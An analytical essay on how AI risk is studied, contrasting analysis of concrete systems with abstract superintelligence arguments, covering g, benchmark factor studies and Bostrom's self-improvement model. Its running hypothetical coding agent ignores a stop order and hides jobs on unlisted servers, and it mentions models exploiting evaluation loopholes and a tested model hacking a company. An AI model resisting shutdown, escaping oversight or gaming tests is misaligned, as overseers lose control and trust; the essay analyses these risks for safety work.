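# Analysing AI Risk: Concrete Systems or Superintelligence

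## Two ways to analyse the risk from AI

AI risk analysis studies how artificial intelligence could cause harm, how likely and severe that harm would be, and what would prevent it. The harms considered range from those caused by faulty medical software to human extinction. Analysts use two methods. System-based analysis starts from a specified AI system, its properties and its setting. Superintelligence-based analysis starts from what any AI far more capable than humans could do and would tend to do. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same danger, partly because they rely on different kinds of evidence.

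Both methods address loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes this danger as a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. One claim about the danger is that a superintelligence would take control from humanity. Another, invented here for illustration, is about a coding agent called Agent K. Its maker has licensed it to 3,000 firms, where 40,000 copies can change live software and start new servers. The claim is that Agent K could keep running on servers its maker does not know about after the maker has ordered it to stop.

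Nobody can run a superintelligence to test the claim about it, so support for the claim has to come from argument. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual one. People cannot state exactly what they want from an AI. An AI with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and to gather resources. AI that improves AI might become far more capable than humans, and by then attempts to correct it would fail. Experiments on existing systems provide evidence about these steps only by extrapolation, but if the steps hold, the conclusion applies to systems that nobody has yet designed.

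The evidence about Agent K is more ordinary. An analyst can give it a stop order inside a sealed copy of a customer's network and watch what happens, list the passwords it holds, and time how long staff take to notice an unrecorded server. Past incidents are also evidence. In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* mentioned a recent case in which a model that OpenAI had tested hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such a case makes the claim about Agent K more plausible but establishes much less about every future AI. Findings about Agent K also go out of date, since they hold for one release with one set of permissions. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

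### Terms and definitions

A model is a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as making predictions or generating text. An AI system is a model together with its tools, permissions, instructions, users and human checks. The same model can be part of a fairly safe system or a dangerous one. For example, removing Agent K's network access and having a person approve each change would change the system without changing the model. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

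Capability means what a system can do on a stated task under stated conditions. Disposition means what it tends to do when it could do several things. Suppose Agent K lacks a permission it needs to finish a job. Whether it can find a way round the block depends on its capability. If it can, its disposition is what leads it to do so or to report the block and wait. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a disposition in this sense, a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

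*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. A single password that opens every customer's servers is a hazard even if nobody ever misuses it. A failure mode is a specific way a system, or the arrangement around it, causes harm. For example, Agent K might use that password to start a job on an unlisted server, so that the maker's stop order never reaches the job. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

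The idea of superintelligence is older than any of these systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued that such a machine could design even better ones, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

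The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most widely quoted modern definition of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" means that a superintelligence need not beat humans in every domain. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives the hypothetical example of one that beats humans in 17 of 20 domains, and contrasts it with a "savant", which beats them in only one or a few. Pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold are savants.

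Neither Good nor Bostrom includes goals, money or access to machinery in the definition. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would be dangerous has to add them as premises.

### Present and future harms

Disputes about superintelligence often get mixed up with a dispute about whether to work on the harms AI does now or on catastrophes it may cause later. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that extreme risks are possible but that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. This position on timing leaves open how to analyse either kind of harm, and all four combinations of timing and method occur.

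| | Analysed through a specified system | Discussed as an abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| **Future catastrophe** | A drug-discovery system, turned to designing poisons, helps a small group build a weapon of mass destruction | A superintelligence escapes control and humanity dies out |
| **Present harm** | A hospital's prediction tool misses two thirds of sepsis cases | AI is killing people through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation |

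The drug-discovery case starts from a real experiment. As Swoboda and colleagues recount, researchers showed in 2022 that an AI system built to create therapeutic molecules could generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. An analyst can then ask who could make the substances and who could deliver them.

The health software company Epic developed the sepsis tool. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but one of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. It was relying in part on a diagnosis that doctors had already made, a flaw that an engineer can find and remove.

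The remaining cell paraphrases remarks that Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made at a conference in Lisbon in November 2025, as quoted in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025). The harms Whittaker listed may all be real, but the list doesn't show which system does what to whom. El Louadi's own division of risks into "observable" and "speculative" has a similar gap. El Louadi classes labour displacement as observable, but the figure of more than 300 million jobs "at risk" is a forecast and isn't tied to a particular system.

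Critics of superintelligence as an abstraction can still care about the future. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but criticise the use of superintelligence as a frame for governing AI.

### The main positions

Bostrom holds that analysis of AI risk should focus on superintelligence, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On this view, the details of a particular system matter little, because an AI far better than people at planning and persuasion would get around any checks its builders had set. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence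 without causing a catastrophe.

Much of the appeal of abstract reasoning is that it can be done before a dangerous system exists. Swoboda and colleagues observe that if a superintelligence does threaten extinction, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly, and a method that must examine a finished system could produce its findings too late. The likelihood of the danger is a matter of judgement. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that, with an unrestrained race, the chance of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%". The news report gives no calculation behind either figure.

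Narayanan and Kapoor argue that superintelligence as people usually conceive it is incoherent, because intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on a single scale. They would instead analyse power, meaning the ability to change the world, which depends on access, resources and other people's consent as well as on capability. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. Bostrom's side would intervene mainly on an AI's goals, because it doubts that anyone can keep very capable AI from gaining power, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that withholding power is more promising.

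Eric Drexler, who has long written about advanced technologies, agrees with them only in part. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* he treats intelligence as a resource for solving problems, supplied by a pool of models that people can copy, combine and update. He accepts that AI could reach a superintelligent level and denies only that it must be a single being with a will. His objection is close to a charge of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing with its own causes and effects. Drexler grants that powerful agents are possible but thinks they add surprisingly little value, because other arrangements would be equally capable. Developers have built agents anyway, so the hazards of agents need study whatever the merits of the alternatives.

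Other critics object to the political effects of talk about superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, James O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology make themselves look like indispensable guardians. He also argues that puzzles about machine minds displace questions about workers, bias and corporate accountability. One of his examples is US Executive Order 14110, which mentioned civil rights and labour but set its strongest requirements for large models trained above certain amounts of computing power. He concedes that the abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk. Whittaker made a similar complaint in 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. In Fast Company Middle East's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says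 AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said that the biggest risk was the corporations that control AI and that Hinton's warnings distracted from it.

A speaker's motive does not settle whether a risk is real, since a company can profit from a true warning and a critic with nothing to gain can be wrong. Motive matters when a claim rests only on the speaker's word, as a probability given without reasoning does, but readers can check an argument with stated premises without knowing who gains from it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss the motives of sceptics in *AI Risk Skepticism*. They think the sceptics are mistaken and promise early on to reveal their motivations, but later say that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

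The complaint that concern about superintelligence diverts attention from present harms could be correct even if superintelligence is dangerous, and it can be checked against evidence. AlgorithmWatch points to $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. But that money might not otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

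Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from public statements and examined four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating the policy debate, companies framing that debate around the future, and legislation aimed at future AI. They found the argument largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk about existential risk. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. They accept that some distraction is possible, and their examples end in 2024. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which runs a petition to halt the development of superintelligence. His affiliation is a reason to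 check the examples, but it doesn't refute the paper's findings, just as the executives' share prices don't refute their claims.

Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that AI may threaten humanity's long-term future and want to study the threat with the methods of ordinary safety engineering. In their view the literature tends to rely on "inchoate hazard analysis", where hazard analysis means a systematic search, before an accident, for the conditions that could lead to one. They borrow a formula from other industries:

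Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The corresponding steps for Agent K might be training it to report blocks, cutting the number of servers it can reach, and keeping backups it cannot alter.

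Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the product by the ability to cope with an accident. People who have lost control of a very capable AI may have no such ability, which would make the risk infinite. The formula could then no longer rank one route to extinction above another, but engineers could still use its factors to decide what to change.

They also count reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If we assume for simplicity that existential catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, each added nine makes a civilisation last ten times longer on average. However, *p* is hard to estimate because there is no record of such catastrophes.

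Someone making or judging an analysis of AI risk can start by asking whether "superintelligence" names a real property, because an argument that uses it as a cause needs rewriting if it does not. The next step is to split the argument for catastrophe into its premises, since a reader may accept some and reject others. For a specified system, the analyst describes its measurable properties, asks what power people have given it, and then traces how a failure could spread through society. Claims about systems that nobody has built need their own standards of evidence. Writing a definition or threshold into a rule comes last, because a mistake in any earlier step will then determine whom the law binds.

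## Testing whether "superintelligence" names a real property

In an analysis of AI risk, "superintelligence" may be shorthand for a long list of tasks at which an AI outperforms people. This use is harmless if somebody could write out the list. The word may also be used to name a cause, as in "the AI would escape because it is superintelligent". Critics who complain of reification object mainly to this use.

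In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead named this kind of error the fallacy of misplaced concreteness. His main example came from physics, where he thought people had confused nature with a simplified picture of matter in which each bit sits in one place independently of everything else. Whitehead accepted that nobody can think without abstractions, but he wanted people to keep checking what each one leaves out.

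### The dispute over g

One of the longest disputes about reification concerns human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, *g*, contributed to performance on all of them.

To extract *g*, a researcher gives several tests to many people, converts the scores on each test to a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component, and it gives each person a score:

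G = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_K z_K

Here the z's are the person's scores on K tests and the v's are the weights. Factor analysis, a closely related method, counts only the variation the tests share. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human scores.

The first component's share of the variance depends mostly on the average correlation between tests. If every pair of K tests correlates at r, the share is r + (1 − r)/K, so ten tests that correlate at 0.4 give 46%. A large share therefore adds little to what the correlations already show, and it does not explain why the tests correlate.

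The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests have about 36 processes in common, and their scores correlate at 36/60, or 0.6. The first component of ten such tests would account for 64% of the variation, which is more than psychologists usually find.

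In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused researchers who studied *g* of treating the output of this arithmetic as a real thing. He opposed the belief that intelligence is "an immutable thing in the head", a phrase of his quoted in The New Atlantis. His mathematical objection drew on the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who had shown that a different choice of axes describes the same correlations equally well, with several separate abilities and no *g*. His other objection was political, because eugenicists had used supposed measures of general intelligence to argue for forced sterilisation.

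Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, reply that a factor can be predictive without being a thing in the head. Scores on *g* help to predict job performance, educational attainment and health. Scores from independently developed sets of tests have correlated above 0.95. Thurstone's separate abilities also correlate with one another, so a general factor emerges from those correlations. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a supposed capacity that causes it. Similarly, a price index can help to predict wage demands, but it does not raise the price of bread. Gould's objection is sound against inferring psychological *g* from the correlations alone, but it does not undermine the predictions.

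Critics who apply the objection to superintelligence make three separate charges. They say that people have turned a property into an entity, that people have put many abilities on one scale, and that "super" suggests a new kind of mind when the only differences are more speed, more memory and more copies.

### A property turned into an entity

Drexler views intelligence as a resource and not a being, partly because the word is ambiguous. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* he points out that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults intelligent for what they can do. Humans always combine the two, but AI developers usually separate them. They train a model, test it and release it, and the released model may learn nothing further from its work. Drexler complains that much of the safety literature nevertheless describes a released system that rewrites itself. He sees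 AI research as a set of tasks, more and more of which AI performs, with no need for a "self" that improves itself.

Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, rejects the picture of AI as a single entity or a separate species. In a post reproduced in *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he compares AI with stock markets and government departments, which also reduce the world to standard inputs and process them on a scale no person could manage. He expects many specialised systems because demand and cost will favour them. He thinks the picture of a single creature leads people worried about safety to look for human-like intent where they should study incentives, and leads policymakers to ask for one regulator where different markets need different rules. Krier adds that he does not mean to play down the risks.

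However, developers build agents on purpose. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that Anthropic had concentrated on making its Claude models the best at agentic coding, in which a model programs over many steps. Krier's own point about demand helps explain why. A firm that wants a software fault repaired overnight will pay for a system that keeps working towards that goal unsupervised. Describing such a system as having goals is no longer mere projection, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't resemble an animal.

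The charge still has some force where a writer is vague about what the entity is. Agent K, the coding agent from the earlier example, has 40,000 copies. "Agent K would resist a stop order" could mean that one copy ignores the order, that many copies ignore it separately because they have the same disposition, or that the copies coordinate. Coordination needs a channel, such as a shared database or a way to exchange messages, and an inspector can look for one. A writer who calls all the copies "the AI" has assumed coordination without giving a reason.

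### Many abilities on one scale

Suppose two systems take tests in programming, planning and spotting fraudulent messages. System A scores 90, 80 and 20. System B scores 60 on all three.

| Weights for programming, planning and fraud | System A | System B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.3 | 60 | A |
| 25%, 25% and 50% | 52.5 | 60 | B |

If programming and planning split the remaining weight equally, the order changes once fraud detection gets more than about 38% of the total weight. The scores don't determine the right weight, and a bank and a software company could reasonably choose different ones.

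A third system, C, scores 95, 85 and 65. It beats A and B on every test, so it comes first under any set of positive weights. Rescaling any of the tests wouldn't change this, as long as higher scores stayed higher. An analyst can show that an AI meets Bostrom's definition in the same way, by comparing the AI with humans in each domain without combining the scores.

The word "virtually" still lets the ranking depend, to a small extent, on how the domains are weighted. A human ranks above the hypothetical AI that wins in 17 of 20 domains if the other three get enough weight. Those three might matter a great deal to a risk analysis, for example if one of them is deceiving a trained inspector.

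The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He holds that concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, free weights and grip strength, and we can say so without assuming that strength has an essence. Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger are harder to rank, because Tyson might win at boxing and Schwarzenegger might lift more. Alexander says that anyone who insisted Tyson was objectively stronger would be reifying strength. He treats intelligence the same way. Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

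The New Atlantis gives the example that dogs read human tone and gesture in ways chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools in ways dogs cannot. Kevin Kelly, whose essay the magazine discusses, concludes from similar examples that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. These cases show that some pairs cannot be ranked, but not that no pair can be, which Kelly's conclusion requires.

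Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disputes about AI to a disagreement about what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single capacity that all systems have to some degree, and pluralists think it consists of many capacities with no common measure. The paper reports that realists see superintelligence as the main risk, while pluralists see various threats that need separate solutions. These views of risk do not follow logically from the views of intelligence, since a pluralist can accept that one system might beat humans at each capacity. Pluralism also has a difficulty, because if every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

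Comparing systems task by task lets us rank them but not measure how far apart they are. Drawing intelligence as a curve that rises from mouse to human to machine requires a scale that measures those distances, and so does predicting that each AI will be twice as intelligent as the last.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known attempt at a universal scale comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give it a formula:

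Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer on which to measure K. Suppose that agent P earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while agent Q earns 0.3 and 0.8. On one machine the maze takes 3 bits and the card game 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. P then scores 0.116 and Q scores 0.050. On another machine the maze takes 6 bits and the card game 3, so P scores 0.039 and Q scores 0.105. (Real environments would need longer programs.) Legg and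 Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, although they found the order of some simple agents fairly stable under natural choices.

The choice of universal machine can change an environment's weight only by a limited factor, because any universal machine can simulate another with a translating program of fixed length. This limit is loose, since a 100-bit translator allows the weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the further problem that environments needing 100 bits or fewer determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments need more.

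The scale is also odd in that a very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes. This is because an agent that reliably avoids reward would reliably collect it if somebody reversed the rewards. If the weights are suitably symmetric, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the formula into a practical test by sampling programs at random from a simple reference machine. Agents expected to be more intelligent scored higher. The paper tried only one reference machine, with minor modifications, and described the measure's dependence on the choice of machine as perhaps its most worrying problem.

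System C escaped the problem by winning everywhere, but no agent can win in every possible environment. If two agents would act differently in some situation, a programmer could write an environment that rewards only the first agent's action, or one that rewards only the second's. Bostrom's definition avoids this difficulty by covering only "domains of interest", but somebody has to decide which domains those are, and anyone who uses the definition should state that choice.

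### A common factor in AI scores

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to AI, using models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews the early work. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models, while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor among 591. Ruan and colleagues (2024) also found a dominant component. Later analyses include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026).

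| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| Kearns | Models on the Open LLM Leaderboard | 19 | 72% of shared variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
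| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |

Each of the 96 configurations in Zhu's study is one model at one reasoning-effort setting, so several may be the same model at different settings. Samples from public leaderboards have a similar weakness, since many entries are modified copies of a few original models.

Even so, the table leaves little doubt that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This holds across subjects. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. As with human tests, the percentages in the table mostly restate such correlations. Zhu's twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, and the formula given earlier predicts a share of 81% from that average.

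Model size may explain the pattern. Kearns found that scores on the dominant factor rose with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns then built a statistical model that accounts for size, two factors of 41% and 36% replaced the dominant one. But a version that left size out and only converted the scores to a logistic scale produced almost the same split, at 41% and 37%. The number of factors therefore seems to depend partly on the scale a researcher uses for the scores.

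Release dates matter too, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the common variation by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5%. Zhu notes that the trend includes real progress, so the adjusted figure can't be treated as the factor's true share.

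Krakauer believes that the common factor has weakened as developers have specialised. Its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months, but each group had only seven models, which is too few to support much. He also subtracted the general factor and found that the remaining scores tended to correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average, which he reads as a trade-off between skills. Most of this effect is arithmetic, because when five tests have almost equal weights in the first component, what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and this forces an average correlation of around −0.25.

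Larger samples give better evidence that one number leaves something out. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models and settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that models can improve on one benchmark as they get larger while getting worse on another. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work from scores on the other eleven benchmarks. Several factors predicted slightly better than one with linear methods, but the single factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

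Epoch AI publishes a single index of capability. It uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale even if the models took different tests. The method assumes that capability has one dimension, but Epoch AI reports that the index matches models' actual scores well. Its analysts also found a weaker second component of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on this component did well at agentic tasks and relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude.

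Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to raise each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI thinks the existence of the Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world.

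Whether the link between skills is deep or contingent matters for risk. If it is deep, a company that trains its model to write better software may also unintentionally make it better at deceiving the people who monitor it. If it is contingent, the company could choose not to pay for training in deception. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. This is difficult for outsiders, who rarely know what was in the training data.

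A general factor is also a limited guide to a particular system. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that the most capable AI may still fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures do not by themselves disprove outstanding general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test also does not justify assuming broad ability beyond the test.

### The bitter lesson

Besides correlations, Alexander cites the history of AI. He says that for years researchers dismissed "intelligence" as a mirage and expected progress to come from linguists and neuroscientists building their expertise into programs. Developers did better by enlarging a general learning system and giving it more data and computing power, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the Bitter Lesson. Alexander says OpenAI succeeded with this "giant blob of intelligence" strategy.

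When developers increased the scale of training, performance rose on many tasks that nobody had programmed separately. This is stronger evidence for a common cause than correlations are, because developers intervened. However, they changed the scale of training, so an explanation can refer to that directly. Alexander was also writing in July 2023, and Epoch AI's later analysis describes developers investing heavily in specialised training data for particular industries. This suggests that general training alone may not be enough, although specialised data might also improve other skills.

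Alexander uses the argument to defend an intelligence explosion as a coherent idea, without claiming that one will happen. He imagines steroids in a box with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger. The example is convincing, but opening the box mostly takes grip strength. Good's argument about machines that design better machines likewise depends on skill at designing machines, and a system that could do little else might have enough of that skill.

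### More speed, memory and copies

A critic may accept that AI could beat humans at every task and still object to the prefix "super". On this view, the prefix suggests a mind that thinks in ways people cannot, but the advantages writers cite are faster processing, more memory and the ability to run many copies. These would let an AI do more of the kind of thinking people already do, without adding a new kind.

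Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require a new kind of mind. It includes a system that does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster, and a large group of lesser intellects whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. His book also includes minds of higher quality, but an argument that relies only on speed or numbers does not need them.

A difference of degree can be decisive when it crosses a threshold set by the environment. Suppose a skilled person would need 40 hours to find an unused server, move a job onto it and remove the entry from the company's records. Staff who check the records every day would have several chances to notice. A system that takes the same steps a thousand times faster would finish in 2.4 minutes, before the next daily check.

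Copies can have the same effect. If an attempt to get round a security control has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a single attempt is a small concern. But if each of Agent K's 40,000 copies makes one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%. Independence is a strong assumption, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way. If they all faced identical controls, 40,000 attempts might be little more likely to succeed than one, so an analyst would have to find out how much the customers' networks differ.

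Alexander's comparison of species supports the same conclusion. He cites research by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and others suggesting that animals' abilities depend fairly directly on how many neurons they have. If that is right, humans differ from chimpanzees in degree, and that difference has had enormous consequences. Alexander also credits reading and writing, which let people pass on what they had learned, so the number of neurons isn't the whole explanation.

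The charge does succeed against arguments that depend on a superintelligence being incomprehensible. Speed alone does not support the claim that humans could never understand a superintelligence's plans, and so could never check them. In a forum post, David Manheim distinguishes a superintelligence with bounded complexity from one that grows beyond any understanding. He observes that superhuman chess is still chess, and that people can follow the games of the program AlphaZero even where its style is alien. He is less sure about a famous move by AlphaGo, which may have been beyond human understanding or may only have required experts to rethink the game. It is uncertain whether plans in politics or business would be as easy to follow as chess, and a writer who relies on either answer has to argue for it.

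### A test for sentences that use the word

A reader can test any argument that uses the word "superintelligence" by replacing the word with a list of abilities, access and dispositions. If the argument still works, the word was shorthand for that list. Otherwise, the argument depended on an unstated premise implied by the word.

The sentence "A superintelligence would copy itself to servers that its makers do not know about" could instead be about a system that can find and use passwords faster than staff can cancel them, can reach the internet and pay for servers, and tends to continue a task after an order to stop. The argument still works, and an analyst can now check whether each part of the description is true of Agent K. Removing Agent K's access to payment, for example, would weaken the conclusion even if its abilities stayed the same.

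The claim that "no restriction could hold a superintelligence, because it would be smarter than the people who designed the restriction" does less well. Being better at planning and programming does not open a lock with no electronic parts. Anyone making the claim needs either to list restrictions and the ability that defeats each one, or to argue separately that every restriction has a weakness such a system could find and use.

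The claim "Superintelligence will arrive by 2035" passes the test once the writer lists the tasks they mean by "superintelligence", but different lists produce different forecasts. Two people who disagree about the date may only have different tasks in mind.

Defenders of the word can object that nobody can list everything a more capable system might do. Alexander makes a similar point when he says that claims about strength break down into a potentially infinite number of smaller claims, so people need shorthand to finish a conversation. But the test only requires a writer to name abilities, not methods or individual moves. A beginner can predict losing to a chess champion without foreseeing any of the moves, because "wins at chess against beginners" is an ability with a known record. A writer can also say "whichever of these abilities the system turns out to have", if the conclusion follows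 for each of them.

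## Separating the premises of the superintelligence argument

The usual argument that a superintelligence would take control from humanity has six premises:

1. AI can exceed humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.
2. An AI that is good at AI research may improve itself quickly.
3. A very capable AI need not have good goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
4. Most goals would give an AI reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.
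5. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
6. An AI with these abilities and goals could overpower humanity.

Some sceptics object that an argument with so many steps is fragile, because a failure at any step would prevent the catastrophe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI is already harmful and that some machines would be disastrous in the wrong hands. But misuse by people is a different danger and doesn't support any of the six premises. The number of steps does matter, because if each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 26% chance that all six were true. The better reply is that the premises are not independent, and that a version of the argument may not need all of them.

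Each premise also relies on something narrower than superintelligence.

| Premise | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| AI can exceed humans | Better results than people get on tasks that bring power, such as hacking and persuasion |
| It may improve itself quickly | Skill at AI research, with enough data and computing power |
| Its goals need not be good | Skill and goals that can vary separately |
| Most goals favour resources and survival | Long-range planning that takes shutdown into account |
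| Training is unreliable | Situations that differ from those in training |
| It could overpower humanity | An advantage at particular tasks, and access to things that matter |

### Bostrom's model of self-improvement

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* includes a simple model of how fast an AI could improve:

Rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Here, I is the system's intelligence. Optimisation power, O, is the effort that people and the system itself put into improving it. Recalcitrance, R, is how much effort each further gain in intelligence takes.

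In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) works through two cases. Both assume that effort rises with intelligence, so that O = αI + β. The term αI is the system's own contribution and β is the contribution of outsiders, such as a team of researchers. If recalcitrance stays at a constant value k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β)/k

and the solution, starting from I₀, is

I(t) = (I₀ + β/α)e^(αt/k) − β/α

This is exponential growth, the mathematical form of the intelligence explosion. While αI is small compared with β, people do most of the work and the curve looks almost straight. Steady progress so far is therefore weak evidence against a later explosion.

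Benthall points out that recalcitrance could rise too, because developers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose it rises in a straight line with intelligence:

dI/dt = (α₁I + β₁)/(α₂I + β₂)

As I grows, the two β terms become negligible and the rate approaches α₁/α₂. Growth is then linear, however intelligent the system becomes. Benthall describes the rate as rising towards this limit, but it would fall towards it if β₁/β₂ were greater than α₁/α₂.

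Other assumptions give other curves. In the table below, intelligence starts at 1, effort equals intelligence, and time is in years.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Intelligence after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 | Exponential | 148 |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | Quadratic | 12 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Linear | 6 |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | Slower than linear | 3.3 |

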